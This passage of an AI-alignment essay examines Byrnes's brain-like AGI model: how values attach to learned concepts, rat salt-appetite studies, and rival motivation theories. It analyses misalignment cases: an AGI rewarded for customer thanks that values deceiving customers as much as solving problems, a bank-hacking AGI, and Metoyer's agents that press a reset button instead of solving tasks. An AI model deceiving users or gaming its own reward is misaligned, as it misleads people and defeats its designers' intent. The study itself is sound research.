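Developers could instead take up the idea of evolution as pretraining. Zador describes two nested loops, in which evolution slowly shapes what an animal starts with and learning then adapts it within a lifetime. He suggests that training an artificial network corresponds to both. Byrnes rejects this picture of the cortex, but developers could still build an AGI that way, as they already do with language models. They could train the world model first, look inside it for the concept they want, and only then write the reward function. This threatens the safety conclusion more than any innate circuit does, because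 the reward function would no longer have to be written before the model learns the concepts.

Byrnes doubts that looking inside the model will be enough. Some of what it learns may be hard to describe at all, like the habits of a charismatic salesperson. There could also be millions of entries to examine, though that matters less if a designer needs only a handful of concepts. He also worries that a brain-like AGI would keep learning while it ran, which is a harder problem to answer. Code that pointed to the right concept in January might point to something else by June, and a company that kept stopping its AGI to check could lose out to a competitor that didn't.

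## The third inference: values that attach to learned concepts

A brain's reward function can't refer directly to a concept if nobody can say in advance where the brain will store it. Yet people come to dread spiders, want money and worry about their reputations. Something must connect innate drives to concepts that didn't exist when evolution shaped those drives, and the value inference depends on how it does so.

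### How a word can make someone shudder

Byrnes's answer is that the brain learns to predict its own innate reactions. Marblestone explains the idea with spiders in Dwarkesh Patel's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a podcast interview. Filled out a little, the example goes like this:

1. Something small and dark moves quickly toward a child's arm. An innate visual circuit detects the size, contrast and speed, and she flinches. A windblown leaf might have the same effect.
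2. The flinch lowers her reward. By itself, this teaches her only to avoid situations very much like this one.
3. A group of cells, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict flinches from whatever was active in the cortex just beforehand.
4. The child's cortex has meanwhile learned a concept of a spider, which becomes active when she sees one, looks at a picture of one or hears the word. It was also active before several flinches, so it becomes one of the predictor's main inputs.
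5. Someone tells her that there's a spider on her back. The concept becomes active, the predictor fires, and she shudders.

Nobody trained the predictor on that sentence, but it works because its input is the concept, which the word also activates. According to Asterisk, this kind of predictor may start with connections from many neurons, and the connections that don't help it predict grow weaker.

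The predictions also influence plans. If the child thinks of fetching a ball from the shed and remembers that spiders live there, the idea becomes less appealing, even though nothing bad has ever happened to her in the shed. She may ask her brother to go instead.

Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), he distinguishes one large predictor from hundreds of small ones. The large one estimates how good a thought is overall, and its output is the learned value in reinforcement learning. The small ones make what he calls visceral predictions, each about a particular reaction or sensation, such as flinching, salivating or tasting salt.

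### What the inference assumes

The value inference extends this account from spiders to everything an agent wants, and from brains to machines. It has four premises:

1. The agent chooses between plans using evaluations that it has learned, and doesn't run its reward function on each plan.
2. Those evaluations respond to the concepts that are active while the agent considers a plan.
3. Reward changes the value of the concepts that were active around the time it arrived.
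4. More than one concept fits the rewards that the agent received in training.

The agent may therefore come to value a concept other than the one its designers intended. Nobody could tell from its behavior during training, because valuing either concept would lead to the same actions. The actions may differ later, when the agent meets new situations or becomes able to create them.

The premise that several concepts fit the rewards is hard to deny, since no training covers every situation. The other three premises are claims about how the agent works, and each has serious alternatives.

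### Sharing credit between two concepts

Suppose a company trains an AGI to help its customers, and the reward function gives 1 point whenever a customer writes "thanks". The AGI has one concept of a problem being solved and another of a customer being grateful, and the two always occur together in training. It estimates how good a plan is by adding up the values of the concepts in it. After each case, it compares the estimate with the reward and changes each concept's value by a quarter of the error.

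| Case | Estimate | Reward | Error | New value of "solved" | New value of "grateful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| After many | about 1 | 1 | about 0 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Now a customer has a difficult problem. If the AGI can solve it only in a way the customer will never notice, the plan is worth 0.5. Falsely convincing the customer that the problem is solved is also worth 0.5, and is probably much less work.

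The even split is a special case. In the usual version of this rule, a concept's value also changes in proportion to how strongly the concept is active. If "grateful" is twice as active as "solved", it contributes 0.8 of the estimate and "solved" only 0.2. The order of learning also matters. If the AGI learned to value gratitude at 1 before it had any concept of a solved problem, no error would be left to learn from, and "solved" would stay at 0. Psychologists call this blocking. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) describes it in animals, where a cue that already predicts a reward can stop the animal from learning about a second cue presented with it.

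Designers usually can't see how strongly an AGI represents each concept, or which it learned first. Predicting which concepts will get the credit is difficult even in existing systems. For example, emergent misalignment, in which language models trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations, came as a surprise.

More varied training would separate the two concepts, but here it would make things worse. The reward function responds to thanks, so cases of undeserved thanks would raise the value of "grateful", and cases of unnoticed help would lower the value of "solved". The AGI's values would end up matching its reward function perfectly while hardly reflecting the company's intentions. Variety helps only if the reward function can detect what the company wants in the new cases.

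An agent that plans also influences which cases it meets. If the AGI happened to value only solved problems, it would have no reason to try deceiving a customer, and so might never learn that deception brings reward.

### Habits and sensations

Values might instead attach to actions. Byrnes gives the example of someone who has walked to a shelf for candy so often that they find themselves walking there without thinking of candy. Similarly, after enough practice, a rat may keep working for food it no longer has any reason to want.

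Byrnes thinks the same mechanism produces such habits. The thought "I'm walking to the shelf" comes so reliably before the candy that it acquires a value of its own, just as the door of the maze did for the mouse. But how much of an agent's behavior is habit matters for safety. If someone moved the candy, an agent that had only habits would have to find it again by trial and error, like the mouse without a world model. The AGI that hacks into a bank is dangerous because it values the balance itself and can think of new ways to raise it.

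Value might instead come directly from sensory states. The agent would predict what it would see, hear and taste if it followed a plan, and an innate rule would score those sensations. Learned concepts would not need values of their own, so the agent's wants would match its reward function as long as its predictions were accurate. Its designers would still have to write a good reward function, and the agent would readily fool its own senses.

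The sensory account can't fully explain what people value. Someone who writes a will cares about events they will never see or hear. The thought of their children being provided for must appeal to them now, as the value inference would predict. For simple needs, though, the sensory account gets something important right.

### Rats that wanted what they had always hated

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats using a tube that delivered liquid into the mouth. A lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound before the rat got a squirt of 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. Nothing the rats did with the levers affected what they received. After at least 50 pairings, they approached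 and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe sodium shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers again without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed and gnawed it, and pushed it down over 1,000 percent more than on any previous day. They showed no extra interest in the other two levers. Several days later, once their sodium levels had recovered, the rats lost much of their interest in the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

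A value that depends only on past reward can't change like this. If each squirt of salt counts as −1 and the learning rate is 0.1, temporal-difference learning gives the lever a value of about −0.995 after 50 pairings. The injection doesn't alter that number, because the rule changes a value only when something happens after the cue. No salt came during the test, so repeated appearances of the lever could have raised its value toward 0 but not above it. Habit can't explain the change either, because the rats had only practiced avoiding this lever.

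Other experiments point the same way. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang et al., 2009) describes rats that had learned to associate a bitter or sour taste with salt after the two were mixed. When short of sodium, the rats drank the bitter or sour liquid even with no salt in it. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (Stouffer and White, 2005), rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another. After both drinks were removed, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. These preferences reversed when the researchers switched which group was deprived.

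Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats must have learned that the lever predicted a salty taste, as well as how unpleasant that taste had been. Otherwise the drugs could not have affected the rats' responses to only the salt lever.

### Five explanations

Byrnes thinks a visceral prediction explains the rats' behavior. The lever made them expect salt on both days, and that prediction went to the Steering Subsystem, where the genome has supplied a rule that salt is good for an animal that lacks it. The same prediction therefore produced a different response once the rats were short of salt. *Neural Networks With Motivation* models this simply by multiplying the amount of salt by a motivation that is normally −1 and becomes +1 when sodium is short. The value of an expected amount of 1 then changes from −1 to +1 without any learning.

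Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and adds them up according to current needs:

V = (need for sugar × V_sugar) + (need for salt × V_salt)

Ordinary temporal-difference learning trains each of these values. V_salt is therefore an estimate of how much salt is coming, and a need for salt can immediately switch its effect from negative to positive. The model requires the brain to track salt as a separate reward from birth. It also predicts that different dopamine neurons will specialize in different rewards. Millidge and colleagues found some sign of this in older recordings, but those covered only 19 neurons from one monkey. Some of the neurons responded more to signals for banana and others to signals for juice.

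Robinson and Berridge favor a model from Zhang's paper, in which the state of the brain's motivation circuits adds an amount, log κ, to a cue's learned value. If the learned value is −1 and log κ rises from 0 to 2, the total changes from −1 to +1. In a later paper with Dayan, Berridge agreed that the model describes this change but doesn't explain how the brain produces it.

A fourth explanation is that the rats used their reward function to evaluate an outcome they had only imagined. Byrnes considered this in an earlier post, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), which he has since marked as out of date. He found it implausible for a brain because reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, circulating hormones and calculations in several regions, and an animal can't easily apply any of these to a hypothetical case.

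In a machine, a programmer can let the planner call the reward function at any time, and AlphaZero's planner can already check whether an imagined position is a win. This is the best reason to doubt that an AGI must choose plans using only learned evaluations. But the function can score an imagined outcome only if the AGI represents it in a form the code can read. For example, code that counts the word "thanks" will also count it in an imagined conversation. And a planner that can't follow every plan to its end still needs a learned estimate of how good the situation is where it stops.

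Byrnes also suggests a more mundane explanation, though he doesn't favor it. Ordinary rats have probably been slightly short of salt at times, and some of their feed was probably slightly salty. They could have learned that salt is good when they were short of it, then generalized to the strong solution. If so, past reward would explain the result.

### Thirsty rats and sugar water

An older experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seems to contradict the salt result. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested them when they were thirsty, with both devices disconnected. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever. The others pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, apparently because they had to find out from experience that sugar water is good for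 thirst.

Byrnes's main explanation is timing. The salt lever stayed out for 8 seconds, and the salt arrived as the lever retracted. The thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap before they could drink. He thinks visceral predictions fade over even a few steps like these, while estimates of overall value reach much further ahead but depend on what was good in the past.

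Some direct evidence supports this. In one of Balleine's studies, rats that had learned to press a lever for food when hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but seldom went on to open the flap. Dickinson had a similar experience in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls.

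The sugar-water result is hard to explain with *Reward Bases*. Under the simplest form of that model, the rats would have learned during training that the lever leads to water, so thirst should have made the lever attractive immediately. Byrnes's version explains both experiments, but he added in January 2026 that he had oversimplified. After gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would presumably have found even the distant thought of it nauseating, so some human visceral predictions must extend beyond a few steps.

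### A more careful version of the inference

The salt experiment shows that a learned cue can carry both a stored value and predictions of things that innate rules respond to. The animal's current needs can determine whether those predictions count for or against a plan. The value inference should therefore be that an agent's wants depend on the stored values of its concepts, on what those concepts lead it to expect, and on its current state. If Byrnes is right about timing, stored values matter most in long plans, which are the plans that worry people most about AGI.

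This version makes testing harder. Anyone who had watched those rats through 50 pairings would have concluded that they hated the salt lever, but a day later that would have been false. An AGI might also have drives that vary, such as a need to recharge or a curiosity that its engineers turn down after training. Its behavior in one state would then not reliably predict what it would want in another, even if it learned nothing in between. But designers might also be able to change what an AGI wants by changing one rule, without retraining it.

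Correlated concepts remain a problem. The lever wasn't salty, and gnawing it had never produced salt, but the rats gnawed it anyway. In a related experiment from 1983, a cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever had opened the salt door, and for others it had opened the water door. When the researchers made the rats short of salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often. Byrnes suggests that the rats had come to associate the whole cage with salt, so they were eager to do something, and pressing the lever was the only obvious option.

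These experiments aren't enough to support the whole inference, because a lever with a sound barely counts as a concept. Dayan and Berridge cite work from 1982 in which rats still revalued salt cues after their neocortex was removed. The evidence that values attach to abstract ideas comes mostly from people, who fear diseases they have only read about and can stick to a low-salt diet however much they crave salt.

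### Caring about other people

Social drives are the hardest case for this account. A predictor of salt learns from the tongue's signals, and a predictor of flinches learns from the flinches that follow, but no sense organ registers that a friend is happy, so it isn't clear what could train a predictor of a friend's happiness.

Innate circuits can detect some social cues, such as faces, laughter, crying and tone of voice. Marblestone imagines his shame if Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, heard him explain LeCun's theory badly. No innate circuit could have evolved to recognize LeCun or a podcast. But if the Steering Subsystem has crude signals of status and friendliness, predictors can learn which concepts go with those signals, and the thought of an annoyed LeCun can then trigger an ancient reaction.

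Laughter may work similarly. Byrnes proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers it when there are slight signs of danger but the animal is basically safe. Tickling or peekaboo meets that condition for a baby. Adults have learned much more abstract kinds of danger, including social ones, so they can laugh at a joke.

One reader asked Byrnes how innate circuits, which don't understand words, could tell that a person, Zoe, is trying to get your attention. He replied that the question has cause and effect backwards. Everyone's brain reacts to being poked and to sounds that are loud, high-pitched or close, and Zoe has learned from experience that these get people's attention. Your name works too, because one of your own predictors has learned that it's a reason to turn around.

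That answer works well for attention, but caring about someone is harder to explain. Suppose that the sound of crying is innately unpleasant. A predictor trained on it might learn to recognize that a friend is suffering, or only that crying is about to be heard. Someone with the first predictor will want to help the friend, while someone with the second could solve the problem by wearing earplugs. This is the choice between "solved" and "grateful" again. Most people somehow end up caring about the friend, even when they learn about the suffering from a letter.

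The reaction also has to depend on who is suffering, since people may feel sympathy for a friend and satisfaction at the same misfortune in an enemy. Under the salt rule, one prediction can have opposite effects in different states. But the body can measure its own sodium, while a person has to learn to tell a friend from an enemy.

On Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, Byrnes says he has no good answer to what reward function would lead to a desire for revenge or a sense of fairness, and that the true answers must be more convoluted than anything he has seen in the literature. His chapter on the subject, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, gives examples of the kind of algorithm to look for, but he doesn't claim that the chapter is complete or accurate.

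The gap only slightly weakens the value inference, because people's social values attach to learned concepts whatever the mechanism turns out to be. It is a bigger problem for any plan to give an AGI human kindness by copying the brain's reward function. Engineers would have to copy whatever assigns credit to the friend rather than to the crying, and nobody has found it yet.

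## Whether rival theories of the brain keep the reward inference

Byrnes describes motivation in terms of reinforcement learning, but many neuroscientists don't. Some think the brain's main job is to keep the body in balance, and others think animals act to make their own predictions come true. The reward inference is no stronger than the case for one school of neuroscience unless it also follows from these rival theories. If it does, it is robust in Levins's sense, as long as the rivals don't all share the same doubtful assumption.

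Few rival theorists deny that something ranks outcomes before an animal has learned about them. They disagree more about whether the ranking is one number or many, and whether the animal maximizes it or only keeps it within limits. An engineer who is right that a ranking has to exist could still run into problems by choosing the wrong form for it.

### Reward as a return to balance

Standard reinforcement learning explains how an animal learns to get more reward, but not why food is rewarding in the first place. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by what an outcome does for the body. Energy, water, temperature and so on each have a set point, the level that is best for the animal. The animal's drive is its distance from those set points, and its reward is the fall in drive:

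reward = drive before − drive after

A review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general formula for the drive:

drive = (Σ |set point − current level|ᵐ)^(1/n)

The sum runs over all the animal's needs, and m and n control the shape of the function. With a single need and m equal to n, the drive is the distance from the set point.

Suppose a mouse's energy reserve has a set point of 10 and a seed adds 3. If the mouse is at 6, eating the seed cuts its drive from 4 to 1, so the reward is 3. If the mouse is at 9, the seed takes it past the set point to 12. Its drive rises from 1 to 2, so the reward is −1. With m = 4 and n = 2, the drive is the square of the distance. The reward for eating the seed is then 15 for a mouse at 6 and 33 for a mouse at 3, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

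Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximizes this reward, discounting later rewards, also minimizes its discounted deviations from the set point. In one of their simulations, an animal learned to shiver at a bell that signaled cold, before its temperature fell.

Some evidence from dopamine fits this picture. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues measured dopamine release while rats chose between food and sugar solution in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (2016). When the rats had eaten or drunk their fill of one, it triggered less dopamine than before, and after they filled up on food, the sugar solution triggered more. The old pattern returned once the rats were hungry again. A fixed rule that takes the state of the body into account could produce these changes, but a fixed number for each food couldn't.

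The reward inference still holds here with little change, because the set points and the formula exist before the animal learns anything, and in a machine the designers would choose them. Byrnes's Steering Subsystem already works roughly like this, since it makes food more rewarding to an underfed animal.

The theory causes more difficulty when it is extended to goals that people set themselves. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that people's financial goals work like set points. Someone who has decided that she needs a million dollars has learned part of her own standard. Something more basic must have made money attractive to her, but nobody could work out the million-dollar figure from that alone.

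### Active inference

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is supposed to do without reward. It holds that an animal acts to avoid surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of what the animal observes. A fish out of water is in a very surprising situation according to its own model of the world, and it can reduce the surprise by flopping back in.

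To choose between plans, an agent has to consider observations it hasn't made yet. It picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write this as:

G = D(Q, P) + ambiguity

Q is the probability of each outcome if the agent follows the plan, and P is the probability of each outcome under its prior preferences. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P and is zero when they are the same. Ambiguity measures how little the agent could infer about its situation from its observations, so other things being equal, the agent prefers a lit room to a dark one. Some versions also favor plans that would help the agent learn something new.

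The prior preferences have the mathematical form of predictions, but they work as goals. A mouse that "expects" to be well fed keeps looking for food until it is. Sajid and colleagues calculate these probabilities from ordinary utilities, U:

P(outcome) = e^U(outcome) / sum of e^U over all outcomes

This lets us describe the same mouse in both theories. Let the utility of each energy level be minus its drive, and suppose that the mouse can only end up at 6, 9 or 12. The drives are 4, 1 and 2, which gives preferred probabilities of 3.5, 70.5 and 26 percent. If the mouse knows exactly where each choice leads, ambiguity is zero and G equals the surprise of the result, which is 3.35 at level 6, 0.35 at level 9 and 1.35 at level 12.

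Eating therefore lowers G by 3 for the mouse at 6 and raises it by 1 for the mouse at 9. These changes are the mice's homeostatic rewards, 3 and −1, with the sign reversed, so the two theories so far differ only in vocabulary.

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) similarly conclude that designers generally have to specify the preferences in advance, because these agents can't learn what they should do, and that this amounts to designing a reward function. They also cite a 2023 proof by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues that a recursive form of active inference maximizes reward in problems of limited length, if the preferences are derived from the reward in a particular way. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes active inference systems whose programmers skip this derivation and reuse reward functions from reinforcement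 learning.

An experiment by Sajid and colleagues shows how much an agent's performance can depend on its preferences. Their agents had to cross a frozen lake, a grid of nine squares, to fetch a frisbee without falling into a hole. One agent's preferences made the frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole. It averaged 99.9 points out of 100, and a reinforcement learning agent that also tracked its own uncertainty averaged 99.8. When the researchers removed the first agent's preferences, it still explored and learned about the lake, but it had no reason to prefer the frisbee to the hole. It ended up at each equally often and averaged 50.

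### Why its defenders say it is different

Sajid and colleagues concede that a preference can be read as a reward "or vice versa", but they still think the theories differ, partly because active inference agents match their preferences instead of maximizing them. A mouse that maximizes reward stays at level 9 whenever it can, and this plan has a G of 0.35. A plan that leaves the mouse at 9 with a probability of 70.5 percent, at 12 with 26 percent and at 6 with 3.5 percent matches the preferences perfectly, so its G is 0. Active inference therefore favors the second plan, even though the mouse sometimes goes hungry under it.

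That is a real disagreement about behavior, though it shrinks as the preferences get stronger. If all the utilities were five times as large, the preferred probability of level 9 would be over 99 percent.

Torresan and colleagues found another difference when they trained agents to cross a small grid. Agents without intermediate goals sometimes rated plans they had hardly tried above plans that led to the goal. D is smaller for a vague prediction than for a confident one of ending up in the wrong place, so not knowing where a plan led improved its rating. A designer who thought of the preferences as an ordinary reward function might not expect this.

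Sajid and colleagues also point out that their agents' preferences are part of the agents themselves, while in textbook reinforcement learning the reward comes from the environment. This is not an objection to Byrnes, because he puts the source of reward inside the brain.

Sajid and colleagues' strongest reason is that preferences can be learned. They gave agents no initial preferences on the frozen lake and let them come to prefer whatever they observed most often. Some agents fell into the hole early and couldn't climb out before the episode ended, so they kept observing the hole and came to prefer it. In other runs, the agents kept finding the frisbee and came to prefer that. When the agents were also learning about the lake, they explored at first, but after five trials they went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues count this as success because the agent has settled into consistent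 behavior.

These agents had no preference between the hole and the frisbee before they began to learn. Their designers supplied only a rule for acquiring preferences, which gives much weaker control than the reward inference describes. But such a rule can't fully explain the preferences of animals. A mouse that came to prefer whatever happened to it most often would learn to like hunger during a famine, so at least some of its preferences must resist being changed by experience.

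Developers don't have to give an AGI that protection. They could use a method like the one in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) to let it learn its preferences from people, much as a songbird may learn its standard from adults. Active inference therefore supports the reward inference only in versions where the important preferences are fixed.

### Drives as limits

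In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize three habits of their own field. Researchers model environments more carefully than agents, treat learning as something that can stop once it finds a solution, and assume that maximizing a reward signal can represent any goal.

The assumption about reward matters most here. Michael Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward function of the usual kind can represent a set of preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that an agent can compare any two outcomes, even ones as different as a walk on the beach and breakfast. Abel and colleagues want to keep reward, but they also want researchers to notice which goals it excludes and to consider other ways of describing goals, such as constraints.

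Hamidi and Deacon go further and argue that living things break two of the axioms. Their case against completeness is that evolution has produced both grass and grasshoppers, and no single scale ranks one above the other. That seems right, but it concerns the results of evolution, and a grasshopper doesn't need to compare itself with grass to choose what to do next.

The case against the axiom of independence is about individual animals. Independence requires that an animal that prefers A to B also prefer a half-and-half mix of A and C to a half-and-half mix of B and C. The animal that can forage on only half its days without exceeding its limit on risk prefers staying at home every day to foraging every day, because constant foraging breaks the limit. Mixing each plan half and half with staying at home leaves the first plan unchanged, but turns the second into foraging on half the days,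 which is within the limit and brings some food. The animal now prefers the second plan, so no single reward that it maximizes on average can represent what it wants.

Hamidi and Deacon think drives are often like this. Too little or too much of something can kill an animal, so it has to stay between the limits. Suppose our mouse only has to keep its energy between 8 and 12. At 6 it has to eat. At 9 it can eat the seed or leave it, since both 9 and 12 are in range.

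| Theory | Mouse at 6 | Mouse at 9 | In place before learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic reward | Eats (reward of 3) | Refuses (reward of −1) | The set point and the drive formula |
| Active inference | Eats (G falls by 3) | Refuses (G rises by 1) | The preferred probability of each level |
| Drives as limits | Eats (6 is out of range) | Does either | The range from 8 to 12 |

The reward inference only requires an entry in the last column of every row, and every row has one. But the mouse at 9 behaves differently if its drive is a limit, so biologists could test that idea by offering seeds to mice that are almost full.

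Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features of an outcome, rather than all carrying the same number. This fits Byrnes's model fairly well, because his Thought Assessors make many separate predictions, but it doesn't fit a designer's plan to write only one number.

### Constructed emotions

Byrnes thinks that the genome supplies many specific drives. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett is much more skeptical about innate categories of emotion. On her theory of constructed emotion, fear and anger aren't hardwired. In an example from *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding*, someone expects to meet a bear and feel bad, and their brain classifies the experience as fear. According to *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, people learn concepts like fear from their own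 past and from other people.

If the categories are learned, something simpler has to come first. In Barrett's theory, the brain's main purpose is allostasis, which means managing the body's resources by anticipating its needs. *Applying the Theory of Constructed Emotion to Police Decision Making* gives the example of standing up. The nervous system prepares the body just beforehand, because fainting would waste energy. Barrett also builds emotions from more basic feelings, which vary in pleasantness and intensity.

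Feelings of pleasantness already rank some states as better than others. A newborn with no concept of fear, or even of cold, can still feel bad when it is cold. It isn't clear how the brain gets from the state of the body to that feeling. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Edmund Rolls objects that Barrett doesn't base her theory on rewards and punishments, which he thinks give animals their goals. But managing resources well requires some standard for what counts as good management, and a newborn must already have one.

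Barrett's theory is compatible with the reward inference, but it would change what engineers could copy from the brain. On Byrnes's account, human kindness depends on particular innate circuits, and someone might eventually find them and write equivalent code. If Barrett is right, there may be no circuit for compassion to find, and the innate part might be little more than bodily regulation and a sense of good and bad.

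### What dopamine signals

Much of the evidence that brains do reinforcement learning comes from dopamine neurons, which often behave as if they signal the prediction error, δ, in temporal-difference learning. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged this interpretation. They proposed that animals look back from a reward and work out what caused it, and that dopamine helps them learn these causes.

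Looking forward from a cue and looking back from a reward can give different answers. If sugar follows every tone but half of all the sugar arrives without one, a tone predicts sugar perfectly, but an animal looking back from the sugar finds that a tone came first only half the time.

Lechen Qian and colleagues later replied with an experiment that gave mice extra rewards. Dopamine responses to the original cue fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when they had a cue of their own. The team argued that a prediction-error model explains both results if it properly represents the waiting time between trials, and that Jeong's model doesn't explain both. The dispute has continued in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which studies the gradual rises in dopamine known as ramps.

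The reward inference doesn't depend on which theory of the brain is right. An animal that looks for the causes of sugar must already treat sugar as worth explaining, and most events aren't worth explaining. The value inference depends more on which theory is right, because the learning rule helps determine which concepts get credit for a reward.

### How much the agreement is worth

Four theories and a dispute about dopamine all allow for an evaluation that comes before learning, but they aren't independent. Two of the theories gave the same numbers for the mouse because one set was a translation of the other. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also notes that Keramati and Gutkin referred to active inference when explaining why desired bodily states exist.

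The theories also share a more basic assumption, that an animal has to keep itself alive. This is hardly in doubt, so the claim about brains looks secure. The assumption doesn't apply to machines, as the agents that learned to like the hole show. An engineer can build an agent with no fixed ranking of outcomes, but then has little idea what it will come to want. That is a good reason to expect careful developers to specify a reward, though some developers may not.

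### An experiment with rewards that run out

The form of the reward matters for safety because rewards that grow without limit can encourage extreme behavior. In Byrnes's example, an AGI rewarded for every extra dollar always has a reason to hack into another bank. If its reward depended on reaching a set point of a million dollars, it would have no reason to go past that amount. Some researchers have therefore proposed rewards with an upper limit as a safer target.

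Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether such a limit is enough. He had already found that a free action that satisfied all of an agent's needs could ruin its performance. In these later experiments, reported in November 2026, he gave agents three needs: to see new things, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need started an episode at 0.5 and slowly grew. The drive, D, was the sum of their squares, so it started at 0.75, and the agent's reward for each step was the fall in D. Over a whole episode, these rewards add up to:

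(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_last−1 − D_last) = D₀ − D_last

Since D can't be negative, an agent could earn at most 0.75 by satisfying its needs. It could earn up to 1 more by completing its task, which in one environment meant finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal within 640 steps. Metoyer then gave some agents a button that reset all their needs to zero.

Of the 80 agents without the button, 71 learned to solve the key-and-door task, compared with 2 of the 80 with the button. On a second task, all 20 agents without the button succeeded, and none of the 20 with it did.

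The agents with the button weren't maximizing reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the key-and-door task and found that in every one, at the settings he used with the button, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing it once or twice and then solving the task. The trained agents earned only about 0.7. Their needs stayed low, but their behavior remained close to random. They pressed the button on 6 to 27 percent of steps, while an agent choosing at random would press it on 14 percent.

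The signal helped as long as the agents couldn't satisfy it themselves. With one common training setting, 11 of 20 agents solved the key-and-door task using the task reward alone. Adding the needs raised this to 20 of 20, and adding the button as well cut it to 1 of 20.

An unlimited reward failed in a different way. When Metoyer gave agents a fixed bonus each time they picked something up or moved a door, all 20 collected it again and again. They averaged about 297 pickups and a bonus of 77 per episode, far more than they could get from the task. Capping the reward removes that incentive, but Metoyer's agents with the button failed even though they would have got more reward by finishing the task.

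A designer who inspected only the best possible behavior would therefore have judged the capped reward safe. Metoyer suspects that nearly random behavior already earned almost all the reward the cap allowed, so the occasional reward for reaching the goal had little influence on learning, but he hasn't tested this. He also used only two small tasks and one learning algorithm, and an AGI that could plan might notice that solving the task earns more reward.

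Penalizing each button press fixed the problem once the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 agents solved the task, and with penalties of 0.1 and 1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 would succeed at 0.1. Animals usually face a penalty like this without anyone setting it. A hungry mouse, for example, has to go out and find food. An artificial agent's hunger is a number in memory, and if the agent can change that number directly, its designers have to make sure that doing so carries a penalty.

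## Evolutionary accident or functional necessity: learning and motivation intertwined

In most reinforcement learning programs, the code that calculates reward is separate from the code that learns from it. In brains, motivation and learning are less separate. Dopamine helps animals learn, but it also affects how they move and how hard they try, and what an animal wants helps determine what it notices and remembers. Engineers can leave this mixing out if it is an accident of evolution, but if intelligence requires it, a separately written reward function may not work, and the inferences drawn from the brain model may be wrong.

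### Kludges, constraints, by-products and necessities

A kludge is a clumsy arrangement that works. For example, one of the nerves to a giraffe's voice box runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several meters.

A constraint is a limit on the changes that evolution can easily make. The giraffe's long neck has seven bones, the same number as a mouse's, apparently because mutations that change this number in mammals tend to cause other defects.

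A by-product accompanies something useful but isn't useful itself. Blood is red because hemoglobin, which carries oxygen, happens to be red. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called such features spandrels, after the tapering spaces formed where a dome rests on arches. In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), they criticized biologists for dividing organisms into traits and proposing an adaptive story for each. Queller (1995) thinks other biologists answered their arguments effectively and that the paper owes its lasting appeal to its rhetoric. Their warning is still useful here. Someone who thinks brains mix learning and motivation for a good reason needs evidence, and so does Byrnes when he finds a good reason for keeping two things apart.

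A functional necessity is a feature that any system must have to do a particular job. Large animals, for example, need some way to move oxygen through their bodies. Oxygen takes two or three seconds to diffuse a tenth of a millimeter through water, but the time grows with the square of the distance, so a centimeter takes about seven hours.

Engineers can ignore the first three if they have a better option, but they can ignore a necessity only if it comes from what animals are made of rather than from the task.

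### Two visual systems

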